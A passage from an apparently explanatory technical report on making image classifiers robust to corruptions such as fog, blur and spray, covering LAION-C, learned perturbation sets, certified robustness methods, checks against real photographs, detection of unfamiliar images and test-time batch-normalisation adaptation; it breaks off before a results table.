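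Accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The large gains show that most of the errors before fine-tuning were avoidable. As the early experiments also showed, a model that can learn a distortion almost perfectly may do badly on it if training did not include it.

However, the figures for two of the distortions need checking, because they don't match the accuracies the paper lists at each level. For stickers, those accuracies average 45.4% before fine-tuning and 61.0% after, a much smaller gain than reported. For geometric shapes, they average 12.3% before fine-tuning instead of 64.4%. The paper also lists accuracy on the strongest stickers as only 14.3% after fine-tuning, so probably no model can reliably classify some of those pictures.

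### Are artificial distortions relevant?

No camera produces an image of a cyclist made from other photographs, so it is fair to ask why a developer should care how a model handles such a mosaic. The work on similarity gives this objection some support. If training on a corruption mainly helps with similar corruptions, a good score on mosaics may be weak evidence that the model can handle lens flare.

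Li and colleagues accept that the distortions in LAION-C are highly artificial. They argue that more realistic ones would not work, because models trained on web images have probably seen all the realistic corruptions already. LAION-C is meant to represent any unexpected corruption a model may encounter. Some of its distortions also roughly resemble problems that occur in practice. Stickers hide parts of an object, as dirt on a lens does, and a faulty video connection can produce images similar to the glitched ones.

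The results suggest that LAION-C measures something related to ordinary robustness but not identical to it. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.66. Ignoring ties, this means they rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order. They rank the other 17% in opposite orders, which could matter to someone choosing between two particular models.

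Models can also succeed on LAION-C for reasons that would not help in practice. Some vision transformers outperform people on pictures heavily covered with stickers, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models use the bits of background still visible. Water in the background is a good clue that an ImageNet picture shows a boat, but it doesn't help with pictures from a harbour camera, which all contain water.

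LAION-C is therefore more useful for comparing general-purpose models than for approving one for a particular camera. The developer of an app that accepts photographs from anyone could run it alongside ImageNet-C and investigate any model that does well on only one of them. The port would learn much more by testing models for its harbour camera on fog and spray. A later section discusses whether even those synthetic tests predict results on real photographs.

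The published LAION-C scores are also out of date. EVA-G, a very large vision transformer, had the highest average at 67.5%, compared with 19.9% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, close to the best person's 55.2% and above the average person's 47.0%. These two multimodal models date from 2024, and their developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores can't be used to judge the leading models of 2026. The code and images are public, so anyone choosing a newer model can run the test on it.

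Public images can end up in later training data, though, and Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. A team that needs a test that stays valid over time can write a few corruption functions of its own, keep them and their output off the web, and use them only on models that are otherwise ready for release.

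## Learning a set of corruptions from examples and proving robustness over it

Staff at a port can photograph the same boats through a clean camera window and a wet one, but they would struggle to write a function for how the water changes the image, because each drop's effect depends on its shape and the scene behind it. Wong and Kolter developed a method that learns a perturbation set from pairs of pictures like these. The learned set has an exact definition, so a developer can search it for corruptions that make the model fail and sometimes prove that it contains none.

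### Learning the set from pairs

The method relies on a generator *g*, a neural network that takes a clean image *x* and a list of numbers *z*, called the latent code. It returns an altered version of the image. One code might produce thin fog and another a strong blur. The learned set is

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x):\ \|z\|\le\epsilon\}$$

This looks like the norm ball from the first section, but ε now limits changes to the code instead of the pixels. A small change to the code can alter every pixel.

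To train the generator, Wong and Kolter used a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks:

1. The encoder sees the clean picture *x* and its corrupted partner *x̃*, and returns a normal distribution *q* of codes that could describe the change.
2. The prior network sees only the clean picture and returns a distribution *p* of codes to expect for it.
3. The decoder, which is *g*, takes the clean picture and a code drawn from *q*, and tries to reproduce the corrupted partner.

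Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\|g(z,x)-\tilde x\|^2\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The KL term, with weight β, keeps the two distributions close. Without it, the encoder could assign each corrupted image its own code, far from the prior, and codes drawn from the prior would decode to meaningless images.

In practice, ε limits the code's distance from the prior's mean, in units of the prior's spread. Wong and Kolter set ε to the largest distance they found when encoding held-out pairs. They would rather have a set that is too large than one that misses real corruptions.

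### What the two theorems guarantee

A learned set is useful for finding failures only if it contains the real corruptions, at least approximately. Wong and Kolter call this the necessary subset property, which requires that some member of S(x) lie within a distance δ of a real corrupted picture *x̃*. For augmentation, random draws from the set should also resemble real corruptions reasonably often. The sufficient likelihood property therefore requires that *x̃* have at least a stated likelihood when the code is drawn at random from inside the ball.

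The two theorems show that a well-trained CVAE has both properties. Let *E* be the average squared error with which the decoder reproduces *x̃*, and let K_i limit the KL term for the *i*-th number in the code. Then there is a code *z* with

$$\|g(z,x)-\tilde x\|^2\le\frac{E}{1-\alpha}\qquad\text{within}\qquad\epsilon=Br+\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i}$$

Here *r* is the radius of a ball that holds a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution, and *B* depends on the K_i. The ball that holds 95% of the encoder's codes must contain a code with an error of at most *E*/0.95, because otherwise the average error would be more than *E*. The rest of the proof calculates how far such a code can lie from the centre of the prior.

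For random draws, the theorem gives a much weaker guarantee, limiting the average error to *H* times *E*/(1 − α), where *H* grows exponentially with *r* and the K_i. Wong and Kolter consider the gap partly desirable, because the set would have no variety if all its members looked like one particular corrupted picture.

Neither theorem shows that training will make *E* and the K_i small, so the developer has to measure the result on new images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the closest member had a mean squared error of about 0.005 and a random member 0.029.

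The theorems also allow the set to contain pictures that no camera would produce. Wong and Kolter give the example of an error that is zero except for a spike. If the spike is 100 high and 0.0002 wide, the average error under a standard normal distribution is below 0.01, but the worst error is 100. On CIFAR-10, a search for the member furthest from the real corrupted picture found an average error of 0.17. This distance isn't necessarily a fault, since a set that includes both fog and blur must have members that look unlike any one foggy picture. Still, somebody should look at the extreme members before counting a model's errors on them as failures.

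### Results on corrupted and relit pictures

For CIFAR-10, Wong and Kolter learned one set from 12 of the 15 standard corruption types, all at severity 5. They left out the three noise types. They then trained classifiers in several ways and tested them on these 12 types and on three that they had kept out of training: Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. They also searched the learned set for the most harmful code within a given radius. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

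| Training | Clean | 12 trained types | 3 unseen types | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
| Directly on corrupted pictures | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random members of the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Most harmful members of the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

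Training on the learned set beat direct training on every measure. One possible reason is that direct training used only the strongest severity, while the generator also produces milder and intermediate versions. Searching for harmful members of the set made little difference to accuracy on ordinary corrupted pictures, so a developer who cares about average accuracy can skip the search and draw codes at random. Training the generator took 22 hours on one graphics card, and adversarial training took another 28.

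The results are less impressive than they first look. The paper's text compares 66% for adversarial training at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for direct training, but the 17.8% was measured at radius 10.2. At radius 3.9, direct training scores 37.2%. The unseen types also include Gaussian blur, which is similar to the defocus blur used in training. AugMix, which was trained on none of the 12 types, reached 82.9% on the unseen ones, even though this rerun scored below its published results.

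Plain augmentation did better than the learned set in an experiment on lighting. The data covered about 1,000 scenes, each photographed under 25 lights. The task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric or paper. A model trained on photographs taken under a single light scored 37.2% on relit test pictures. Training on the relit photographs raised this to 45.2%, while training on the learned set gave 41.5% with random members and 41.7% with the most harmful ones. The generator may have provided little useful variation beyond the 25 real photographs of every scene.

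Adversarial training did better on the most harmful lighting in the full learned set, by 35.4% to 27.1%. But the same generator produced both the training and the test pictures, which favours the model trained on its pictures. For a camera exposed to ordinary lighting changes, the relit photographs themselves are the better training material.

Learning the set may not take many pairs. In a test on handwritten digits that had been rotated, resized and moved, one altered copy of each digit was enough to learn the set about as accurately as an unlimited supply of copies. Water on a window varies in more ways than those digits did, so one pair per scene may not be enough for the port.

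### Learning without pairs

Pairs are often hard to collect. A fixed camera can photograph the same quay in clear weather and in snow, but a car can't easily repeat a drive with every pedestrian in the same place. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) uses a "model of natural variation", which may be a known function or a learned generator. Its training method searches for the settings that most increase the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the resulting images.

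Their learned version translates between two collections of pictures, such as clear and snowy ones, so nobody has to match individual photographs. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the paper, reports that on datasets of digits and traffic signs, the method clearly outperformed ordinary and norm-bounded training under conditions including haze, snow, and changes in lighting and contrast.

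Without pairs, the generator may learn differences between the collections that the corruption didn't cause. If a port's snowy pictures all date from winter, when fewer yachts are out, the generator may learn to remove yachts as it adds snow. The label "yacht" would then be wrong for the altered picture. Pairs avoid most of this problem because both photographs show the same boats.

Wong and Kolter suggest that other kinds of generator might improve on their CVAE. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, can produce more realistic images than a simple CVAE, and limiting a diffusion model's random inputs would also define a set S(x). But the two theorems apply only to CVAEs, so the developer would have to measure whether the set contains the real corruptions. Proofs would also be harder, because they have to follow the calculation through every step.

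### What a proof covers

A search for harmful codes may miss some, while a proof covers everything in its set but nothing outside it. A picture with only two pixels can illustrate both points.

Suppose the pixels have values *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2, and a classifier answers "boat" whenever the score 2*a* − *b* − 0.5 is positive. The clean picture scores 0.5. Adding the same amount *t* to both pixels changes the score to

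$$2(0.6+t)-(0.2+t)-0.5=0.5+t$$

The score is therefore at least 0.3 for all of the infinitely many brightness shifts from −0.2 to 0.4. The pixels stay between 0 and 1 throughout this range, so clipping can't affect the result.

Multiplying both pixels by 0.4 lowers the contrast. They become 0.24 and 0.08, the score falls to −0.1, and the model no longer detects the boat. The pixels change by 0.36 and 0.12, less than under the largest brightness shift, which changes both by 0.4. Even though the change is smaller, the proof doesn't apply because the new picture isn't in the set it covers.

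The developer could add a proof for contrast. Multiplying both pixels by *s* gives a score of *s* − 0.5, which is at least 0.05 for every *s* from 0.55 to 1. But the two proofs don't cover darkening combined with contrast loss, which needs its own proof. If the picture first darkens by 0.2 and then loses contrast with *s* = 0.55, the pixels are 0.22 and 0, and the score is −0.06.

### Bounding the output over a range

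A real network has millions of such calculations with nonlinear functions between them, so nobody can write its score as one short formula. Verification programs instead calculate bounds on each layer's output and use them to calculate the bounds for the next layer. The proof succeeds if the final bounds guarantee that the right answer scores higher than every other.

Simple limits can fail to prove a true claim. With brightness shifts from −0.2 to 0.4, *a* lies between 0.4 and 1, and *b* between 0 and 0.6. A program that keeps only these two intervals has to allow for *a* = 0.4 together with *b* = 0.6, which gives a score of −0.3. No brightness shift produces that picture, but the intervals don't record that the pixels change together. Cutting the range of shifts into three equal parts solves the problem here, because the lower bounds on the score are then 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. But the number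 of parts grows quickly with the number of parameters.

DeepG bounds each pixel's value above and below by linear functions of the parameter, such as a rotation angle, which preserves more of the relationship between pixels. Semantify-NN expresses the transformation as extra layers in front of the classifier, so that a verifier built for norm balls can work on the parameter instead of the pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) compares both with its own method by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which the method proves that the label stays the same over the whole parameter range.

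On CIFAR-10, DeepG certified 62.5% of the pictures for rotations of up to 10 degrees, while simple intervals certified 20.2%. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified only 10.6% and simple intervals certified none, while Semantify-NN certified at most 49.4%. Neither DeepG nor simple intervals certified any pictures for joint changes in contrast and brightness of up to 30%.

### Random smoothing over the parameters

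TSS makes copies of the picture with random amounts of a change applied, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. This avoids tracing limits through the network. The guarantee holds for this combined system, called a smoothed classifier.

Gaussian blur shows how the proof works. If α is the variance of the blur's bell curve, blurring by α and then by β is the same as blurring once by α + β. A picture that fog or bad focus has not touched but a Gaussian blur has therefore behaves like the clean one with a larger random blur. Suppose the program draws the extra blur from an exponential distribution with rate λ, and the classifier answers "boat" for a share *p* of the random copies. When the picture arrives already blurred by α, no amount of total blur becomes more than e^{λα} times as likely as before. The wrong answers had a share of at most 1 − *p*, so they now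 have at most e^{λα}(1 − *p*). "Boat" stays in front as long as this is below one half, which means

$$\alpha<\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

With an average random blur of 10 (λ = 0.1) and *p* = 0.99, the guarantee holds for any α below 39, or a standard deviation of about 6 pixels. With *p* = 0.9, it holds only up to α = 16. The argument requires no analysis of the network's internals, so it also works for large networks.

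The trick works only if applying the blur twice gives another blur of the same family. Motion blur doesn't meet this condition, because two equal streaks in the same direction combine into one that is brighter in the middle. For changes like this, TSS can use a grid of parameter values. It proves that the classifier tolerates a certain amount of pixel change around the image at each grid point, and that the images for all values in between differ from a grid point's image by no more than that amount. Li, Rimanic and colleagues developed this method for rotation and scaling, and describe how to extend it to other changes in which pixel values vary continuously.

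The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on 500 pictures from each dataset:

| Change | MNIST (28 × 28) | CIFAR-10 (32 × 32) | ImageNet (224 × 224) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 90.6 | 63.6 | 51.6 |
| Brightness | 98.2 | 87.0 | 70.0 |
| Contrast and brightness | 97.6 | 82.4 | 61.4 |
| Blur, movement, contrast and brightness | 90.2 | 58.2 | 32.8 |

The blur in the top row has a standard deviation of up to 4 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 6 for the other datasets. Brightness and contrast vary by up to 50% on MNIST and 40% on the others. The combination in the last row uses much narrower ranges, such as 20% for brightness and contrast on ImageNet, and still has the lowest figures.

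For blur, the accuracy these proofs guarantee is close to the accuracy measured under attack. On ImageNet, the strongest attack the researchers tried reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy to 52.6%, one percentage point above the certified figure. An ordinary network's accuracy fell from 74.4% on clean images to 8.2% under attack.

The guarantees can be wrong because the program estimates *p* from random copies. Li, Rimanic and colleagues allowed a 0.1% chance of error and used 100,000 copies of each picture for the changes in the table, on a computer with one Tesla T4 graphics card. Smoothing also takes extra time in use. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and the system runs the classifier on 100 copies of each, it needs 3,000 runs a second.

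### Exact proofs for blur

Robustness to some blur filters is much simpler to prove. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers filters that replace each pixel with the average, median, minimum or maximum of a square around it. The side of the square must be a whole number of pixels, so a 224 by 224 picture has only 223 possible versions for each filter, and a program can run the classifier on all of them.

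A blur that varies continuously needs a different method. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents an exact verifier that can handle a set of blurred pictures if they form a union of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides. Blends of a picture with one fixed blurred copy meet this condition because they lie on a straight line. In the two-pixel picture, suppose each pixel takes a share *t* of its value from its neighbour. The score is then 0.5 − 1.2*t*, so the model still recognises the boat for every *t* up to 0.4, but not at 0.5. Widening a Gaussian blur moves the pixel values along a curve, which the verifier can't represent exactly.

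*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by the Hebrew University and Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, to verify a wildfire detector for aircraft. A distant fire covers less than a pixel, but the infrared sensor's optics spread its light over a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Manufacturing tolerances make this spread vary between sensors. The team wanted to prove that the detector finds the fire for every position within the central pixel, every permitted amount of blur and every brightness in the required range.

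The manufacturer's blur function was too complicated for the verification program, so the team trained a small network to imitate it and placed it in front of the detector. The detector itself has about 92,000 parameters and looks at two frames of 25 by 25 pixels. Each proof concerned one background and had a limit of four hours on one graphics card:

| Result | Backgrounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|
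| Proved | 548 | 2 hours 14 minutes |
| Found a fire that the detector misses | 212 | 44 seconds |
| Ran out of time | 1,251 | 4 hours (the limit) |

The counts add up to 2,011, though the paper's set-up description gives 1,698. Its average time for all backgrounds, 2,188 seconds, can be reproduced only by counting the unfinished attempts as zero. Counting each of them as four hours brings the average to about 3.1 hours and the total to over 6,200 hours of graphics card time. The program also checked a simpler property with one parameter, which requires that a brighter fire never lower the detector's confidence below its starting value. It settled every case within about five minutes and found violations in 44% of them.

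The proofs apply to the imitation network, not to the manufacturer's function. Refaeli and colleagues checked on sample values that the difference between the two is smaller than the sensor's noise, but they have not proved this for the whole range and list it as future work. Each proof also covers only one background, so the 548 backgrounds that passed are evidence, but not proof, that another would pass.

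### Proofs over learned sets

A developer can apply the same methods to a learned set by treating the latent code as the parameter. Wong and Kolter used random smoothing on the codes of their CIFAR-10 corruptions. With the strongest noise they tried, they certified 39.4% of the test pictures up to a radius of 3.9, which covers the codes of about half the real corrupted pictures. They certified none up to a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters of the codes.

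The half of the corruptions within a radius of 3.9 are mostly the easier ones. Even at a radius of 5, the set leaves out fog, snow, frost, elastic distortion and frosted glass blur. It consists largely of defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression. The proof therefore does not cover fog, though a port that read "certified for half of all corruptions" might think its camera was partly safe in it.

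Smoothing also made the classifier less accurate on unseen corruption types. With the weakest noise, it scored 92.5% on the 12 trained types, better than any model in the earlier table. On the three unseen types it scored 84.2%, compared with 89.9% for adversarial training. On relit pictures, a smoothed model labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly, and Wong and Kolter could certify only 12.4% over half the lighting range.

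In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), Wu, Tagomori and colleagues prove robustness without relying on random samples. They join the generator to the classifier and verify the two as one network. Generators often end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that many verification programs can't handle exactly, so they first enclose the curve between straight lines. If the program finds a picture that seems to fool the classifier, they check it against the true curve. If the picture is an artefact of the straight lines, they tighten the lines around that point and try again.

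The team learned a separate set for each corruption and tried to certify 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures, with 20 minutes for each:

| Corruption | Certified at radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Gaussian blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

These results don't show that the classifier copes better with blur than with fog, because each generator has its own scale, and a radius of 0.5 may mean a trace of blur but a good deal of fog. The share of codes inside the ball also depends on the number of dimensions. If codes follow a standard normal distribution, a ball of radius 0.5 holds about 12% of them when each code has two numbers, and less than one in a million when it has ten. A certificate for a learned set should therefore come with sample pictures from the edge of the ball, or at least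 the share of real corrupted pictures inside it. A picture without a certificate may still be safe, since the program may have run out of time before proving it.

Wu and colleagues also compared training methods on digits slanted by a learned generator. With model-based augmentation, a version of the approach of Robey, Hassani and Pappas, they could certify 86.6% of 500 correctly classified digits at radius 0.1, compared with 62.4% after ordinary training. Knowing the corruption in advance helped, but the test could not measure robustness to a different corruption.

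Their classifiers are smaller than common ones such as ResNet, and progress on size has been slow. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) included a benchmark for learned corruptions, which again required proofs about slanted handwritten digits. Generator quality is a separate obstacle. Kireev and colleagues point out that it had kept an earlier method, which searched a generator's output for harmful pictures, from working beyond simple datasets.

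A full proof is therefore unlikely to be practical for a modern boat detector looking through the port's wet window, but searching the learned set for failures is still practical. Wu and colleagues recommend that people inspect the pictures on which a model fails. If a picture looks like a real view through a wet window, the detector needs more training. If it looks like something no camera would take, the generator is inaccurate and the port needs to photograph more pairs.

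## Checking synthetic results against real images and handling missed corruptions

Most results so far come from clean photographs corrupted by a program. In 2020, two research groups reached opposite conclusions about whether such results predict how models perform on real pictures.

### The dispute

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The synthetic conditions included 38 corruptions. The natural ones used unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure.

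More accurate models tend to do better on every test, so the team separated robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary models, which predicts a model's accuracy on the new test from its accuracy on the standard one. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and its predicted accuracy:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

If the curve predicts 63% for a model and the model scores 65%, its effective robustness is two points (invented figures).

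Many training methods gave high effective robustness on synthetic corruptions but almost none on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was only 0.24. Training on far more data gave small gains on several natural datasets. At best, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, the paper that introduced DeepAugment, compared synthetic blur with real blur. They searched the photo site Flickr for ImageNet class names together with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. The table shows error rates in per cent:

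| Model | Four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |
| With speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 |
| With self-attention layers | 62 | 56.5 |
| With Stylized-ImageNet | 61 | 56.7 |
| With pre-training on ten times more data | 59 | 54.8 |
| With DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| With AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| With DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
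| ResNet-152 | 58 | 54.3 |

The ten models rank in nearly the same order on both tests. Of their 45 pairs, 41 keep the same order, three are reversed and one is tied. In the reversed pairs, the error rates on real images differ by at most 0.2 points, which is too little to matter with 1,000 photographs.

The size of the improvement carries over less well to real images. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the synthetic error by 20 points but the real error by only 7. Using a larger network, ResNet-152, lowers them by 7 and 4.4 points. A developer who relied on the synthetic test would have picked the right model but expected almost three times the actual benefit. Part of the gap may come from photographs too blurred or ambiguous for any model to classify.

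### How similarity could reconcile the two studies

The two studies compared synthetic corruptions with different kinds of real images. A photograph blurred by a shaky hand looks much like one blurred by a program. ImageNetV2 contains mostly ordinary photographs that differ from the original ImageNet images in how people selected them, and there is no obvious reason why training on altered textures should help with that. Mintun and colleagues' minimal sample distance, which measures how close an augmentation comes to a corruption, suggests the same explanation, although neither study calculated it.

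Other results in the Hendrycks paper fit this account. One of its datasets contains pictures of shopfronts, which the model must classify by type of business. A ResNet-50 trained on North American shops had an error of 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% on pictures from an older camera system and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the error on the French pictures only to 55.4%, and the other augmentations raised it. A corruption benchmark can't be expected to predict performance on the French pictures, because a difference in architecture is not a corruption.

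On paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, which have unusual textures, DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues also found that this combination had substantial effective robustness (11.2 points) on the same images, so the two groups agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

*Suppress and Diversify* applies the standard corruptions to the ImageNetV2 photographs. The 11 models it lists without its own method rank in the same order there as on ImageNet-C, apart from one tie. Changing the photographs but not the corruptions therefore hardly affects the ranking.

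Hendrycks and colleagues collected real blurry photographs, and their results support using synthetic blur to choose between models for blurry conditions. They collected no other real corruption, so snow, fog and sensor noise need separate checks. Their claim of "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks therefore goes too far.

### Tests with real cameras

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) ran such a check for light and camera settings. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room with two ceiling lamps. They photographed each picture many times, switching the lamps on and off and varying the shutter speed, the aperture and the ISO setting, which controls how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

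The team fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways and measured its accuracy in per cent:

| Fine-tuning | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and mirroring, with half the images from ImageNet-ES | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

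Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to the colour changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the photographs by 1.3 points. Real photographs from the same room did help, even though they showed different pictures from the test photographs.

Another result in the paper suggests the opposite. A published ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% across the manual camera settings, while an ordinary one scored 50.2%. But the paper lists a larger pre-training dataset for the robust network, so the augmentations may not account for the whole difference. The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem, but it used only a small set of images, which may have been too few for the augmentations to help. Together, the two results don't establish how much these augmentations help with exposure.

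Unlike most objects, a screen gives off its own light, so Baek, Han and colleagues photographed printed pictures under six kinds of lighting for *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025). *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) notes that room light can be tested more realistically with prints. With automatic exposure, 12 models averaged 90.7% on the original pictures, 59.8% on photographs of the screen and 34.2% on photographs of the prints.

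Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for pictures shown on a screen, but better for prints. This may simply be because a bright screen in a dark room causes a camera's light meter to give a wrong reading. A port that tested its camera by photographing pictures on a screen could easily draw the wrong conclusion about how automatic exposure performs in daylight.

Real weather is harder to control. Michaelis and colleagues' detector, trained on daytime driving images, lost more than a quarter of its performance at night, but the night images also showed different streets and traffic. ACDC, a driving dataset that Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool published in 2021, reduces this problem by pairing each of its 4,006 images of fog, rain, snow or darkness with an image of roughly the same place in clear daylight. The paired images show the same road and buildings but different cars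 and pedestrians.

### A check that a developer can run

A developer can test a synthetic corruption by photographing the same scenes with and without the real one. For spray on the harbour camera's window, the check could go as follows:

1. Staff photograph several hundred moored boats through a clean window, then wet the window and photograph them again. The camera, its settings and the light stay the same.
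2. They label the boats in the clean photographs and use the same labels for the wet ones, after checking that a person can still see each boat.
3. The developer applies the synthetic spray function to the clean photographs and adjusts its strength until it does about as much damage as the real spray. Otherwise, a difference in strength could look like a fault in the function.
4. Several models classify the clean, wet and synthetic images. They should include models with different training, because near-identical models provide little to rank.
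5. The developer compares the two rankings, the accuracy each model loses, and the boats it misses.

A rank correlation summarises the comparison. For *n* models it is

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For the blur experiment, this gives (41 − 3)/45 = 0.84. A high value supports using the function to choose between models, but not to predict the chosen model's exact accuracy.

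Small differences between models can reverse by chance. Suppose that, out of 400 wet photographs, model A alone is right on 50 and model B alone is right on 30 (invented figures). A leads by five points, with a standard error of about 2.2, so its true lead could be from about half a point to nine points. Photographs of the same boat are not independent tests, so the developer should calculate the uncertainty by boat.

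If the rankings disagree, the function may omit something important, such as the bright halo around a wet light. The developer can correct it or use the real photographs instead. Agreement on spray doesn't validate the fog function, so each important corruption needs its own check.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

The list will still be missing some corruptions, and the system may encounter one in use. It can respond only if it detects that something is wrong.

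The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. If the classifier gives "boat" a probability of 0.55 and the threshold is 0.70, the system does not rely on the answer. Newer detectors also examine the network's internal features, but their developers designed them mainly to recognise objects outside the model's list of classes.

Baek and colleagues tested five detectors on ImageNet-ES, counting a detector as successful if it accepted the pictures the classifier got right and rejected those it got wrong. Two older methods, confidence and ODIN, tracked the classifier's accuracy fairly well across 54 combinations of light and camera settings. ViM, a newer method, often accepted pictures taken at settings where the classifier was almost always wrong, even though it was the best of the five on pictures of unknown objects. A port should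 therefore test its detector on degraded pictures of ordinary boats, not just on pictures of objects the classifier has never seen.

Rejecting doubtful pictures also loses some correct answers. Suppose a classifier is right on 700 of 1,000 pictures taken through spray, and the threshold rejects 200 of its wrong answers and 100 of its right ones (invented figures). Accuracy on the remaining pictures rises from 70% to 86%, but somebody has to deal with the 300 rejected pictures.

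A system can also monitor a stream of pictures instead of judging each one separately. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, compared the average and spread of a network's internal values on corrupted pictures with those on clean ones. The larger the difference, the more errors the network made. For a corruption type they had already measured, they could estimate accuracy from this difference to within one or two points, without labels. For a different type in the same category, the estimates were typically off by 5 to 15 points. The method should therefore be better at detecting a missed corruption than at measuring how much it lowers accuracy.

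### Refusing, handing over or taking another picture

The operating conditions should state what the system does when it reaches their limits. A fog sensor, a clock or a calculation of the sun's position can show that a limit is near without relying on the vision model. These methods do not catch missed corruptions that occur within the limits, such as insects on the lens on a clear day, so the system also needs a detector that analyzes the images.

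Handing over works only if a person or another system can take over in time. The harbour camera can alert the harbour master, who can check the radar. A car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres a second, so its software has to warn the driver well before it can no longer detect the road, and may have to slow the car first.

Refusing to grade poor images can also do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues mention clinics in Thailand where an eye disease classifier tuned in a laboratory performed worse in the field. Beede and colleagues studied these clinics and reported in 2020 that the system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, partly because the rooms were dim. Some patients whose photographs were rejected had to travel to a specialist.

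Sometimes a system can handle a corrupted image by taking another picture. Lens, a program introduced in a 2025 study by Baek and colleagues, photographs a scene with different settings and keeps the picture that gives the classifier the highest confidence. On the prints, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 17.6% with automatic exposure to 43.3%. A better exposure can record detail that a model could never recover from a nearly black or nearly white picture.

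Lens needs time and a still scene. Capturing all 27 pictures took 2.41 seconds, though a version that used only the quickest settings took 0.16 seconds. Lens can also select a picture that the classifier confidently misclassifies.

### Adapting the model to incoming pictures

A model can also change while it is in use. The simplest way to do this is to adapt batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales the values of each internal feature. During training, the network records each feature's mean and variance. In use, it subtracts that mean and divides by the standard deviation, so that the next layer receives values in the range it was trained on.

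Fog may shift a feature's mean and standard deviation. Suppose they are 4 and 2 on clean images, but 2 and 1 in fog. A value of 3 is then well above average for a foggy image. With the clean-image figures, the network converts it to (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5, as if the feature were weak. With the fog figures, it gets (3 − 2)/1 = 1.

Schneider and colleagues estimate the new figures from unlabelled pictures and blend them with the old ones:

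$$\mu_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t,\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+N}$$

Here *s* marks the statistics from training and *t* those from the *n* incoming images. The weight *w* of the incoming images grows with *n*, and a larger *N* gives the training statistics more weight. With *N* = 16 and eight foggy images, *w* is one third. The mean in the example becomes 3.33 and the variance becomes 3, so the original value of 3 is normalized to about −0.2. Blending makes only part of the correction, but it is safer when there are too few images to estimate the statistics reliably.

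The table shows mean corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better:

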